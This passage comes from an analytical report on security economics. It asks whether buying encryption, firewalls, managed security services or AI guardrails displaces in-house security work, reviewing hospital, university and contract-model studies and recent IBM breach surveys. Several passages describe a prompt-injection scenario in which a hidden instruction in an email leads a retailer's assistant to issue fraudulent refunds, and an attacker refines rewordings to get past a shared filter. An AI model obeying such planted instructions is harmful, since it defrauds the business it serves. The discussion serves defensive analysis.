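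The results for particular kinds of breach are even less certain. The paper's summary attributes the increase to employee fraud and lost equipment rather than theft. When the researchers compared each hospital with itself, encryption was associated with a 0.7-point rise in each of fraud and lost equipment, and with no clear change in theft. But in the model based on state law, the estimate for lost equipment was not statistically significant, and the estimate for theft was the largest of the three, though very imprecise. The fraud estimate ranged from nearly zero to 0.7 points across the methods, and there were only about 64 fraud cases.

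### Did encryption make people careless?

Miller and Tucker suggest that staff take less care of a laptop when they believe its data are safe, and that hospitals with encryption become complacent about which insiders can open which records. They call this speculative. They had no data on training, manual procedures or access management, so they could not check whether any of these declined.

If encryption did cause the increase, there is still a good argument that it did so by changing somebody's behaviour. Disk encryption can't by itself make a nurse leave a laptop in a car, so its direct effect should be zero or a reduction.

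The argument fails because public breaches are a poor measure of risk here. Lost and stolen equipment made up about three quarters of the cases. Encryption makes a lost laptop's contents unreadable to whoever finds it, but the loss could still make the news and enter the data. Suppose a hospital loses ten unencrypted laptops a year. It then buys encryption, lets more staff take records home, and loses twelve, two of which have the password attached. Public losses have risen by 20%, while the number of lost laptops that a stranger could read has fallen by 80%. The staff have changed their behaviour, as Peltzman's drivers did, but most patients are better off.

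Better record-keeping could produce the same numbers. A hospital that has to encrypt every laptop needs a list of its laptops, and with a list it is more likely to notice when one goes missing.

The rise in fraud is the more worrying result because encryption doesn't protect against an employee with a valid login. If hospitals neglected access control after buying encryption, that would be the most damaging kind of displacement. But fraud also rose by about one point a year at hospitals that set up a central store of financial data, a larger increase than the one associated with encryption, so thieves may simply have been drawn by the data.

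The study is therefore decent evidence that buying encryption didn't reduce public data losses, but weak evidence of displacement. The estimate based on the legal exception applies only to hospitals that bought encryption because the law rewarded them for it. Miller and Tucker suggest that these hospitals may have installed the software less thoroughly than hospitals that wanted to protect their patients' data. Organizations that buy guardrails for legal reasons might do the same.

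### Sorting hospitals by their breach records

Angst and colleagues studied whether the value of security technology depends on how thoroughly a hospital builds it into daily work. They expected symbolic adopters, which buy technology largely for appearance, to benefit less from it than substantive adopters. Their data cover 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013, with 3,998 hospitals in the first year and 5,882 in the last. They measured investment by counting how many products a hospital had from a list that included firewalls, antivirus software, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanners, so each product counted the same whether every department used it or only one did.

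No database records whether a hospital adopted something symbolically. The researchers inferred it with a growth mixture model, which sorts cases into hidden groups according to how they change over time. Each hospital has a row of up to nine entries, one for each year, showing whether it had a breach. The model assumes that every hospital belongs to one of two groups but isn't told which. In each group, the yearly probability of a breach, p, follows a formula:

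log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bt + (c + dt)s.

Here t is the number of years since 2005 and s is the hospital's average number of security products. a and b set the group's starting risk and its trend, while c and d set how the risk varies with the number of products. Each group can have its own values. The software searches for the values that make the breach records most probable, then calculates each hospital's probability of belonging to each group.

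The researchers compared group membership with seven hospital characteristics only after this step. They reported that hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to be small, old, for-profit and faith-based, to belong to small hospital chains, and to have adopted fewer new technologies of other kinds. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, because they thought such hospitals care more about research than about IT, but found the opposite.

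In 2005 the two groups' predicted risks differed by 0.3 percentage points, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The symbolic group's predicted risk was 1.5 points higher than the substantive group's in 2006 and almost 38 points higher in 2013. The substantive group's predicted risk stayed roughly flat after 2006.

Such a large gap implies that the symbolic group was very small. Only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, so a group whose risk was 38 points higher than the other's can't have contained more than about one hospital in 18. The theory describes symbolic adoption as a common response to outside pressure, but the symbolic group in the model appears to be a few hospitals with unusually bad records.

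### Did the technology help anyone?

Angst and colleagues' estimates don't show what their introduction states, that security investments prevented breaches over time but only for substantive adopters. In the substantive group, each additional product was associated with 46% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and that relationship didn't change significantly afterwards. In the symbolic group, the number of products made no clear difference at first, but the odds associated with each product rose by about 6% a year. By 2013, on the central estimates, an extra product was associated with 45% higher odds of a breach in the symbolic group and 71% higher odds in the substantive group.

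So more technology was not associated with fewer breaches in either group. The groups differ in how their overall risk changed over time. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that substantive adopters saw no improvement, and describe the benefit as avoiding a loss.

The study also doesn't show that firewalls cause breaches. The listed products included intrusion detection, and a hospital that can detect intruders will have more breaches to report. Hospitals with more valuable data also have more reason to buy protection. The researchers related each year's products to later breaches, and each year's breaches to later purchases, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that hospitals were just buying products in response to breaches, but it doesn't rule out a lasting difference between hospitals that buy many products and those that buy few.

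The paper's comparison found no significant difference in breach risk between symbolic and serious adopters in 2005, and higher risk for symbolic adopters from 2006 onwards. In an interview published by the University of Alberta, co-author Emily Block said that symbolic adopters "actually have fewer data breaches" than serious ones, "but only in the short term". She explained that staff make mistakes while they learn a new system, and hospitals that never really use the system avoid those mistakes. That is plausible, but the data hardly support her claim, because the short term can only mean 2005, and the data set contains nine breaches from that year.

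The jump to 202 breaches in 2006 is also suspicious, and the count falls to 37 in 2007. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the chain, because most of them shared an index of patients. One incident at a large chain could therefore count as dozens of breaches. Angst and colleagues counted 515 hospitals with a breach, and they mention that Kwon and Johnson identified 234 using the same databases for 2005 to 2010. There may be good reasons for the broader count, but it makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is, since fifty entries from one stolen laptop tell us little more than one entry would.

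### A circular classification?

The researchers use a model to group hospitals by their breach records, then use those groups to explain the same records. A group defined by its rising breach rate will have a rising breach rate, so the group's label does not explain the rise. The researchers did not visit any hospitals to check whether intrusion detection was switched on.

A model of this kind can also misclassify unlucky hospitals as a higher-risk type. If 938 breaches were spread at random over 5,882 equally careful hospitals, about 67 hospitals would still have two or more. Counting chain-wide breaches at every member hospital would create more of these repeat cases. A two-group model fit the data somewhat better than a one-group model, which suggests that risk differed between hospitals but doesn't explain why.

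The researchers' best defence is that they formed the groups without using the seven characteristics. Six of the seven theoretical predictions about who would be in the high-risk group were correct, which gives the label some independent support. This defence is reasonable, but small and old hospitals might have more breaches simply because they have less money and older computers.

Unfortunately, the paper's own correlations sit badly with the reported grouping.

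| Characteristic | Reported symbolic adopters | Raw correlation with having a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Size of hospital | Smaller | Larger hospitals: +0.28 |
| Use of other new technology | Less | More technology: +0.25 |
| Teaching hospital | No | Teaching: +0.22 |
| Size of hospital chain | Smaller | Larger chains: +0.21 |
| Ownership | For-profit | For-profit: +0.10 |
| Age | Older | Older hospitals: −0.07 |
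| Religious affiliation | Faith-based | Faith-based: +0.02 |

Small, old, non-teaching hospitals with little new technology had fewer breaches, the opposite of what we would expect if they made up the group whose risk rose sharply. Only the correlation for for-profit hospitals clearly fits the reported grouping. The disagreement on five of seven characteristics is hard to dismiss, although raw correlations can mislead because they don't adjust for the other characteristics.

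One possible explanation, based on the appendix, is that the researchers attached a list of characteristics to the wrong group. In the statistics software's output, the group with steeply rising risk is group 1. The characteristics that the paper assigns to symbolic adopters appear under a heading that makes group 1 the baseline, so they should describe group 2. If the heading is correct, the hospitals whose risk rose were mostly large, young, non-profit teaching hospitals with plenty of technology. The output contains other labelling inconsistencies, so only someone who reran the model could be sure.

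Even without this doubt, the study would be weak evidence of displacement, because it doesn't compare how much in-house work hospitals did before and after buying a product. At most, it shows that some hospitals kept buying security technology while their breach records got worse. That could also happen if they had never done much in-house work.

Companies that use guardrails leave better evidence of symbolic adoption than hospitals did. The product's settings show whether it blocks flagged content or only records it, and its access logs show whether anyone opens the alerts. A researcher could avoid the circularity by classifying buyers from those records before counting incidents.

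### Buying before a breach and buying under pressure

A hospital may buy protection because its staff have identified a risk, because it has just lost data, or because a law requires it. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that the result depended on the reason for buying and not on the product alone. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* reports that the study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years.

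They used a hazard model, which estimates the rate at which organisations that have not yet had a failure go on to have one. A hazard ratio of 0.96 means the rate is 4% lower for each additional unit of spending. In one version of the analysis, they estimated the cost of six purchased controls: antivirus software, encryption, firewalls, intrusion detection, spam filters and user authentication. Spam filters are fairly similar to AI guardrails, since they also screen incoming text and have to balance missed items against false alarms.

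| Spending on security controls | Hazard ratio without legal pressure | Hazard ratio with legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| After a failure | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Security spending before a failure was associated with fewer failures, but spending after one made no measurable difference. Where a law applied, the benefit of early spending fell from about 4% per unit to about 1%. Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments do more good than involuntary ones.

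Kwon and Johnson's finding conflicts with that of Angst and colleagues, who found that hospitals with more products had more breaches, even though both teams took their technology data from HIMSS and the periods overlap. The teams counted breaches across a chain differently, which probably explains some of the conflict. Kwon and Johnson also accounted for when hospitals bought products, while Angst and colleagues used each hospital's average number of products over the whole period. That average can't distinguish a hospital that bought five products and then had no breaches from one that bought five after a breach.

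The early buyers' advantage may come as much from the hospitals themselves as from the products. A hospital that buys intrusion detection before anything has gone wrong probably employs someone who already thinks about security. That person may also review permissions and close old accounts, so the hospital might have had fewer failures even without the product. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for this self-selection, but such corrections depend on having measured whatever makes the early buyers different.

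Learning from attacks can still be useful, despite the weak result for spending after a failure. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues proved in a game-theoretic model that a defender who reacts to attacks can do about as well as one who plans ahead, provided the defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one. A retailer overreacts in this way if it buys an injection filter the week after a fraudulent refund and never asks why the payment tool allowed the refund.

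The result on legal pressure bears most directly on displacement. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course page about the paper, gives the likely reasoning, which is that an organisation under a mandate may work to satisfy it instead of analysing its own threats. If so, the requirement to buy a product has displaced threat modelling, and the product does less good because nobody has worked out where it is needed.

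The estimates also fit a more cheerful explanation. Legal pressure may have already pushed hospitals to fix their worst problems, leaving less for an extra firewall to prevent. The smaller benefit would then reflect diminishing returns, and patients would still be safer under the law. In the same model, the law was associated with a 79% lower failure rate before any spending on controls, though that figure is too large to take at face value, since states with such laws may differ from others in many ways. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether hospitals under legal pressure did less threat modelling, and Kwon and Johnson had no record of that.

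According to the course page, investments also had stronger effects on failures caused by outsiders than on those caused by insiders. Miller and Tucker identified a similar weakness in encryption. Firewalls and filters stand between an organisation and the outside world, so they do little about a clerk with a valid password or, in the retailer's case, an assistant with too much access to the payment tool.

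### Weak hospitals and strong ones

Outside pressure may help organisations that were doing very little. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) examined how compliance and actual security affect each other in 243 hospitals, comparing those with mature security operations to those without. Compliance significantly improved security in hospitals with immature operations but had no effect in those with mature ones. Breaches damaged compliance only in hospitals with mature operations.

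This fits the earlier numerical example, in which a company with no in-house work had nothing to displace and gained from any filter that worked. A rule that forces a careless hospital to encrypt its laptops and write down who may open patient files will probably do some good. The zero effect in mature hospitals is more ambiguous. Security there didn't get worse on average, which suggests that compliance didn't seriously displace good in-house work. But compliance could also have displaced some useful work while adding an equal amount of protection, and the data would look the same in either case.

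This study measured whether hospitals believed they complied with the law. Managers may be wrong about this, perhaps more often at immature hospitals. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* adds that hospitals which maintained and regularly updated a security plan got far more from their security investments. Kroll has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security services, and it helped run surveys that Kwon and Johnson used. But the conclusion is also what one would expect if products and in-house work complement each other.

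An earlier survey comes closer to measuring in-house work directly, because it covered policies and audits as well as technology. *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011) draws on a telephone survey of managers at 250 healthcare organisations in December 2009. Technical controls alone had no significant effect on breaches. Preventive policies, such as checking patients' identities, were associated with fewer breaches, as was combining preventive technology with regular audits of who had viewed what information. How well managers thought their organisations complied with the law was unrelated to the number of breaches.

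We would expect that pattern if technology and in-house work are complements. But the paper reports work in progress, and its estimates are unstable. The estimate for prevention policies changed from a large reduction in breaches to an even larger increase once the researchers added combinations of practices to the model. The likely cause is that organisations had, on average, 96% of the preventive technical measures and 95% of the prevention policies in the survey, which left very few organisations without them for comparison. A single survey also can't show whether buying technology led anyone to drop an audit.

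Research outside US hospitals has reached similar conclusions about technology alone. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 companies listed on US stock markets for eight years and concluded that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless the company also becomes more aware of threats and of the available defences. *European Hospitals' Transition Toward Fully Electronic-Based Systems* surveyed European hospitals and found that 59% protected the confidentiality of data sent electronically, but only 18% controlled access to the workstations that held sensitive records. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it can't show whether protecting transmitted data had displaced work on workstation access or whether the hospitals had never addressed workstation access.

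### What carries over to guardrails

The better-supported finding in this research is that security technology does little unless people also do related security work, which is a weaker claim than displacement. A hospital that never had access rules gets little protection from insiders when it buys encryption, but the purchase has displaced nothing. It needs to write access rules, and blaming the encryption or delaying its purchase would be a mistake. A hospital that stopped reviewing its access rules after buying encryption needs to find out why, since the next product might have the same effect.

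Many hospitals that now adopt AI probably have little in-house safety work for a guardrail to displace. HIPAA Journal reports on a benchmark in which healthcare organisations covered 86% of recommended practices for email protection, but an average of only 31% across the four functions in the US government's AI risk framework. Coverage was lowest, at 24%, for measuring risks. Organisations that do so little measurement would also get limited value from a guardrail if nobody measures its results.

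Between 2005 and 2013, hospitals were moving their records onto computers while they bought security products, so their exposure grew along with their protection. Companies that deploy language models are in the same situation. A retailer might buy a guardrail in the same month that it lets its assistant issue refunds as well as answer questions. If incidents then doubled, an analyst who only compared the totals before and after the purchase would blame the guardrail or the team's complacency, when the new payment tool would be the likelier cause. A fair comparison would use incidents per thousand conversations, calculated separately for conversations where the assistant could spend money and those where it couldn't.

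The exception for encrypted data suggests how a stronger study of guardrails might work. If an insurer began offering a discount to companies with a guardrail, but only in some countries or above a certain company size, some companies would buy one because of the discount and not because they were unusually careful or had just had an incident. Researchers could compare them with similar companies that were not eligible. They could count permission reviews and release tests in the months before and after the discount began, instead of waiting years for a few hundred public breaches as Miller and Tucker did.

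## Studies of outsourced security

Displacement should be easiest to find in organisations that outsource part of their security. Companies often hire a managed security provider, an outside firm that usually handles monitoring or prevention, to avoid building their own team. In a 2013 panel discussion carried by the mailing list Information Security News, providers said that large customers typically hired them instead of perhaps 20 security staff. The main statistical study of whether outsourcing makes organisations less safe found that those that outsource suffered fewer breaches.

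### Universities that outsourced their security

Liu, Huang and Lucas (2017), in *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches*, followed 505 US higher education institutions for four years. They found, after correcting for self-selection, that institutions that outsourced their information security were less likely to have a breach. This estimates the full effect of buying, R(1, e₁) − R(0, e₀), which includes any harm from reduced in-house effort. The institutions may well have done less security work themselves, but if the estimate is right, the outside firm more than made up for any reduction.

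Universities choose whether to outsource, which can cause the same selection effects as in the hospital studies. Researchers usually correct for this in two steps. They first use each university's size, budget and other records to predict how likely it is to outsource. Some universities outsource despite a low predicted chance, probably for a reason missing from the records, such as a president who is worried about breaches. The researchers then add this unexplained part of the decision to their model of breaches, so that they don't mistake that reason's effect for an effect of outsourcing.

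This works well only if the researchers have an instrument, such as a state purchasing agreement that makes a provider cheap. Without one, the answer depends heavily on how they assume the hidden reasons are distributed.

Breaches at universities are also rare, which makes any estimate fragile. EDUCAUSE's *Foundations of Information Security* (2014) counts 562 reported breaches at 324 institutions between 2005 and early 2014, and estimates that about 7% of US institutions had at least one. That implies roughly 4,600 institutions and 1.4 breaches a year for every hundred of them. At this rate, 505 institutions would have about 27 breaches in four years. If a fifth of them outsourced, we would expect five or six breaches in that group, and a count of three would look like a halving of the risk. Large universities probably have more breaches than this average, so the study may have had more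 breaches to analyze.

In 2020 the same researchers published *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, a journal article on 504 institutions over four years. Its title, abstract and keywords cover the conference paper's other finding, that universities with centralised IT decisions had fewer breaches, but don't mention outsourcing. Maryland Smith (2020), the business school where two of the three researchers work, also presented the research as a finding about centralisation. The omission may be innocent, since journal referees often ask for a paper to stick to one subject, but the estimate may also have weakened under closer checking. Either way, the outsourcing result deserves less weight than the centralisation result because the researchers left it out of their own summary.

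The finding they kept is that centralising in-house management decisions helped most at universities with a varied mix of systems, where it is presumably hardest to know what needs protecting. That fits the card-industry evidence, in which many companies that fell out of compliance had no proper inventory of their systems.

Some research seems to point the other way. Rice Business' *The Data Security Paradox*, an article on work by Sharad Borle and Ravi Sen, is subtitled "Outsourcing security can make company data more vulnerable, rather than less." But the first key finding it lists links a higher risk of data theft to investment in certain security measures, not to outsourcing. The hospital studies found the same pattern, and it has the same possible explanations. *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments in Reducing Organizational Security Breaches* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021)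 found that security investments reduced breaches in US hospitals that had digitalised little and increased them in highly digitalised ones. Whether a study finds that investment helps or harms could therefore depend on which hospitals it included.

### How hard each side works

*Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?* makes the usual economic case that hiring a provider cuts costs and frees resources for other uses. It adds that the return can turn negative if the provider's interests differ from the client's. The two also face what economists call double moral hazard, in which both are tempted to do less than they should and neither can easily see how hard the other is working.

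When a company outsources its security, both the company and the provider may put in too little effort. Most contracts address this with a refund after a breach, but *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) shows that refunds can't solve the problem. A large refund gives the provider a reason to work but lets the client relax, and a small refund does the reverse.

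Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, apply this to a company that buys a web application firewall to satisfy PCI DSS and has other controls behind it. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both, so the chance of a breach is

a(1 − qₖ)(1 − qₛ),

where a is the chance of an attack, qₖ is the client's effort and qₛ is the provider's. Here we can read each effort as the share of attacks that side would stop.

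Some invented figures show what happens to in-house work. Suppose that an unprotected company would lose $100,000 a year, and that an effort of q costs either side $200,000 × q² ÷ 2. Stopping a fifth of attacks then costs $4,000, and stopping half costs $25,000. If the provider refunds a share β of any loss, the client bears only the rest. It adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves:

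(1 − β) × 100,000 × (1 − qₛ) = 200,000 × qₖ,

and the provider's own condition is

β × 100,000 × (1 − qₖ) = 200,000 × qₛ.

| Arrangement | Client stops | Provider stops | Breach losses | Cost of protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provider | 50% | 0% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Provider refunds the whole loss | 0% | 50% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Provider refunds half the loss | 20% | 20% | $64,000 | $8,000 | $72,000 |
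| Provider refunds the whole loss, but only if the client stops at least a third of attacks | 33% | 33% | $44,400 | $22,200 | $66,700 |

With a full refund, the provider displaces all of the client's work and nobody gains. The half refund is more troubling because breach losses rise from $50,000 to $64,000, yet both firms would sign the contract since the total cost is lower than with no provider. If some of the harm falls on customers whose data leak, and the firms don't count it, the contract could leave firms and customers worse off overall.

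The conditional refund has the lowest total, and Hui and colleagues prove that a well-chosen threshold gives the best possible outcome in their model. Even then, the client's effort falls from 50% to 33%. We should expect some displacement when two parties share a job sensibly, so a fall in in-house hours doesn't by itself show that a purchase went wrong.

After a breach, someone has to check whether the client did its part. The check can be fairly rough, a result that the home university of two of the researchers highlights as surprising (HKUST, 2021). The model also predicts that a client less skilled at security than its provider is more likely to rely on the provider's firewall and reduce its own effort. Most companies that buy a firewall are in this position.

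The result depends on how the two sides' work fits together. If an attacker can get in through either side's defences, one side's effort is worth little without the other's, and under the best simple refund each does half of what it should. If each side protects a separate part of the system with separate losses, a simple refund works well as long as the provider pays only for breaches of its own part. The retailer with the refund assistant faces both layered and separate risks. A hidden instruction in an email has to get past the filter and then the limit on the payment tool, as in the table. A database lookup that matches on surnames is a separate problem, and a vendor's promise to pay for attacks its filter missed would give the retailer no reason to neglect it.

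Most actual refunds are small. Hui and colleagues surveyed published contracts and found that Dell SecureWorks refunded a thirtieth of the monthly charge and Trustwave refunded one day's charge, both usually only if the client had met stated obligations. IBM's premium service paid up to $50,000 a month. Negotiated contracts can be more generous, and providers on the 2013 panel put typical liability at $40 million. But Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* (2024) warns that if a provider fails to maintain a security system, the failure may count as poor service instead of a data-security violation, even if it leads to a breach, which would put the client's claim under a lower cap.

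A client that can recover only a day's fees still bears almost the whole loss, so compensation gives it little reason to reduce its own security effort. Under these contracts, the model predicts shirking by providers more than by clients. In-house work could still fall because people overestimate the provider or its fees use up the budget, but the model leaves out both effects.

### Paying one firm to prevent and detect breaches

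Clients who can't observe a provider's effort could pay for results instead. Ding and Yurcik conclude in *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* that the best contract ties each period's payment to the provider's performance. This assumes that the client can judge that performance, which is difficult when a successful thief leaves no obvious sign.

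*Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) examines the common arrangement in which one provider both prevents and detects breaches. A provider might face a 20% chance of a breach and a $50,000 penalty for each one that comes to light. If it doesn't look for breaches, outsiders such as banks or the police discover 40% of them, and its expected penalty is $4,000. If it spends $1,000 on looking and reports 90% of breaches, its expected penalty is $9,000 and its total cost is $10,000, so it loses $6,000 more by doing its job properly.

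The client could hire a second firm to look for failures. That firm would have no failures of its own to hide, but Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan find that splitting the work creates new conflicts between the client's interests and those of the two providers. It also wastes knowledge, since the people who set up a defence often know best where it is weak. Splitting the work can be worse than using one provider.

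The researchers propose a different contract that outperforms both. G5 Cybersecurity's *Want Better Security?* describes one such design, from research for a 2010 workshop, in which the provider pays a penalty for a breach but earns a reward if it reveals the breach itself. In the invented example, a reward of about $33,300 would make looking for breaches cost the provider the same as not looking. The provider would still lose about $16,700 on each breach it reported, so it would have a reason to prevent them.

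Providers can also mislead clients about which risks they face. *Information security as a credence good* (Ke, Hui and Yue, 2013) compares security to other services in which the seller also makes the diagnosis, because a client without expertise can't easily tell whether it needed what it bought. Sometimes a provider has a good reason to leave data unprotected. *Managing Security Outsourcing in the Presence of Strategic Hackers* models a provider and an attacker who chooses targets. The attacker in the model gives up on less valuable data, so the provider needn't protect all of it. A client with no security staff would struggle to tell whether its provider had left data unprotected for this reason or out of neglect.

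The detection problem applies to guardrails because a filter's log doesn't show what the filter missed. A vendor that wants to renew the contract has little reason to look for misses. To find them, the retailer would need to keep testing the filter with its own hostile emails.

### Buying for reasons other than better security

*Sourcing Information Security Operations* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2017) shows that when one company's breach has no effect on any other, a company outsources security only if the provider does the job better. When breaches can spread between companies or move customers between competitors, a company may outsource to a provider that is no better, or keep the work in-house even though the provider is better.

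In the model, a breach at one shop can send its customers to a rival. Shops then have more reason to outsource security if the provider makes breaches less likely to spread between them, and less reason if it makes breaches more likely to spread. The effect reverses if a breach scares customers away from all online shops. Neither result depends on whether the provider stops more attacks than an in-house team would, so a security service's popularity is weak evidence that it works. A vendor's list of guardrail customers is likewise weak evidence that its guardrails work.

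Legal requirements are another reason to buy security services. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) finds that a mandatory standard makes a provider work harder and take on more clients. Each client gets better protection but shares a provider with more companies, and a breach at one can harm the others. In 2013, for example, attackers in South Korea used compromised accounts on the update system of AhnLab, a security software firm, to spread malware to its customers.

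A formula from the 2019 model shows how this can backfire. If each of m clients has a breach probability p, and a breach at one costs every other client a fraction e of its system's value, each client's expected loss, as a share of that value, is

p × [1 + e(m − 1)].

Suppose the chance of a direct breach (p) is 10% for a company that protects itself and 6% for each client of a provider with 50 clients, and the chance that a breach at one client spreads to another (e) is 1%. The provider's clients then have an expected loss of 8.9%, compared with 10% for the company that protects itself. If a new standard leads the provider to lower p to 5% but also increases its client list to 120, each client's expected loss rises to 11%, even though a direct breach is less likely.

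Hui, Hui and Yue conclude that certification schemes and audits of managed security may be inadvisable. This seems too strong as general advice, because the result holds only when the standard is strict and spillovers between clients are serious. If e were 0.1% in the example, the standard would lower the expected loss from 6.3% to 5.6%.

### The risk of using what everyone else uses

Attackers can also harm many customers of one product without first breaking into the vendor. In *Competition and Cybercrime*, Marti (2024) matched records of data breaches to the technology products that US healthcare providers used, mainly electronic health record systems. Hospitals followed their purchasing groups or the local market leader and did not seem to choose products for their security. They hardly responded when a product's weaknesses became public.

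Hospitals that used a vulnerable product or shared a vendor with other large providers had more breaches. Marti's explanation is that finding a way into a product takes work, but an attacker can then repeat the attack on every customer with almost no extra effort until the vendor fixes the flaw. A popular product therefore gives the attacker more targets for the same work than an obscure one. After a breach, hospitals kept their records vendor but bought security technology, which helps explain why studies keep finding more security products at hospitals with more breaches.

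Universities also share suppliers. In July 2026, UpGuard reported that 80% of universities used the same 11 vendors. UpGuard sells ratings of suppliers' security, so it profits from worry about them. It also warned that a rarely used vendor isn't necessarily a lower risk. It found that 67% of suppliers served five or fewer universities, and their tools may still handle sensitive data or connect to critical systems. A university that switched to a little-known product would avoid relying on the same vendor as many others, but might get worse software.

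An attacker could buy the same guardrail filter as a retailer, test rewordings of a hidden instruction until one gets through, and send it to every shop that uses the filter. Wide use also helps the defence, because the vendor can correct the weakness for all customers at once. The outcome depends on how soon somebody notices the attack, and a fraudulent refund that looks routine might go unnoticed for months. A $500 limit on the payment tool reduces the loss whichever filter the retailer uses, so retailers that buy a shared product have a reason to keep working on permissions in-house.

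### What 63% of breaches can't show

Critics of outsourcing often cite a figure from Trustwave, itself a managed security provider. Nearshore Americas' *Outsourced IT Functions Still Cited As High-Risk Source of Data Breaches* reports that Trustwave's 2013 review of more than 450 breach investigations linked over 63% of them to outside IT providers. This figure can't be interpreted clearly without knowing what share of all companies used such providers.

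Suppose for the moment that "linked" only means the victim used an outside provider, and let s be the share of all companies that used one. The breach rate among users, divided by the rate among non-users, is

(0.63 ÷ s) ÷ (0.37 ÷ (1 − s)).

| Share of all companies using an outside IT provider | Breach rate of users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4 times as high |
| 63% | The same |
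| 90% | About a fifth as high |

The same 63% could therefore mean that outside providers are dangerous, harmless or highly protective. A more obvious example is UpGuard's finding that 97.4% of universities have at least one Microsoft product. We would expect about 97% of breached universities to have one even if Microsoft's products had nothing to do with the breaches.

Trustwave may instead have meant that the outside provider was responsible for the weakness the attacker used. That would be more informative, but we would still need to know what share of the victims' systems outside firms ran. If they ran 80% of the systems, for example, and caused 63% of the weaknesses, they did better than the victims' own staff. Trustwave also drew on cases that clients or law enforcement brought to it, and companies that call in outside investigators may tend to have few technical staff of their own.

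Nearshore Americas cites a second survey, by the Ponemon Institute, in which 65% of companies that outsourced work involving consumer data had suffered a breach of such data. It gives no figure for companies that kept the work in-house. Most of the outside firms in both sources probably did general IT or data processing, so neither source provides much evidence about hiring a security firm.

### People or a filter

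Managed security providers differ in how much work they take over. According to Abnormal AI's *Cybersecurity as a Service (CSaaS)*, a traditional provider monitors systems and forwards alerts for the customer to investigate. In a newer service, managed detection and response, the provider's own staff investigate. *Outsourced incident management services* (Reyes, 2015), a master's thesis based on interviews with managed security providers and an independent expert, gives the shortage of skilled staff as one reason companies need such help.

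A guardrail product is closer to the traditional service, because the deployer has to deal with its alerts. A university that replaces an analyst with a service that investigates reduces its in-house hours, but the service still does the analyst's work. If a retailer replaces an analyst with a filter, nobody does the investigating that was part of the analyst's job.

The university result therefore applies poorly to guardrail products. Liu and colleagues studied outsourced security in general, and any benefit may have come from outside specialists who had time to investigate problems. If a filter alone were enough, the hospital studies would probably have found clearer benefits from buying products. The contract models apply better because they depend on what each side can observe and who pays for a breach, which are similar for a guardrail vendor. But their predictions about how much effort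 people put in have not been tested for either guardrails or managed security.

Some companies may soon be able to buy AI security products and the staff to run them together. ITPro's *Why the MSSP model is broken, and how to fix it*, an opinion piece, argues that no single AI security vendor offers everything a security team needs, and that managed providers should combine the products into a service staffed around the clock. For a retailer with no security staff, that would resemble what the universities bought. The outside analysts could investigate a suspicious refund overnight, but the retailer would still need to tell them which refunds it allows.

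## Incident reports from companies using language models

Most of the breaches in the card, hospital and university studies happened before companies gave language models access to customers' data. Newer incident reports cover AI systems and often explain what went wrong, but they seldom record whether the company had bought a guardrail product. They are therefore better evidence of which controls were missing than of why they were missing.

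### IBM's survey of breached organisations

Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have recently had a data breach. IBM sponsors the study and analyses and publishes the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach of an AI model or application. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of that group lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. Only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data.

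According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full study, "proper" controls meant role-based access, which ties permissions to a person's job, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The 2025 edition was the first to include questions about AI security, and its headline results were similar (IBM, 2025).

| Share of breached organisations | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
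|---|---|---|
| Had a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Had an incident involving unapproved AI | 20% | 43% |
| Had an AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Required strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Used AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Audited regularly for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
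| Tested AI by attacking it | 22% | 25% |

The figures in the last four rows from IBM and the Ponemon Institute's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) are shares of the organisations that had a governance policy, so the shares of all organisations were lower.

The fall from 97% to 92% is too small to mean much, since it reflects about two organisations with proper controls in 2025 and ten in 2026. The rise from 13% to 21% is larger, but each edition covers different organisations, and more of them presumably had AI systems to breach by 2026. Another 8% in 2025 didn't know whether anyone had compromised their AI.

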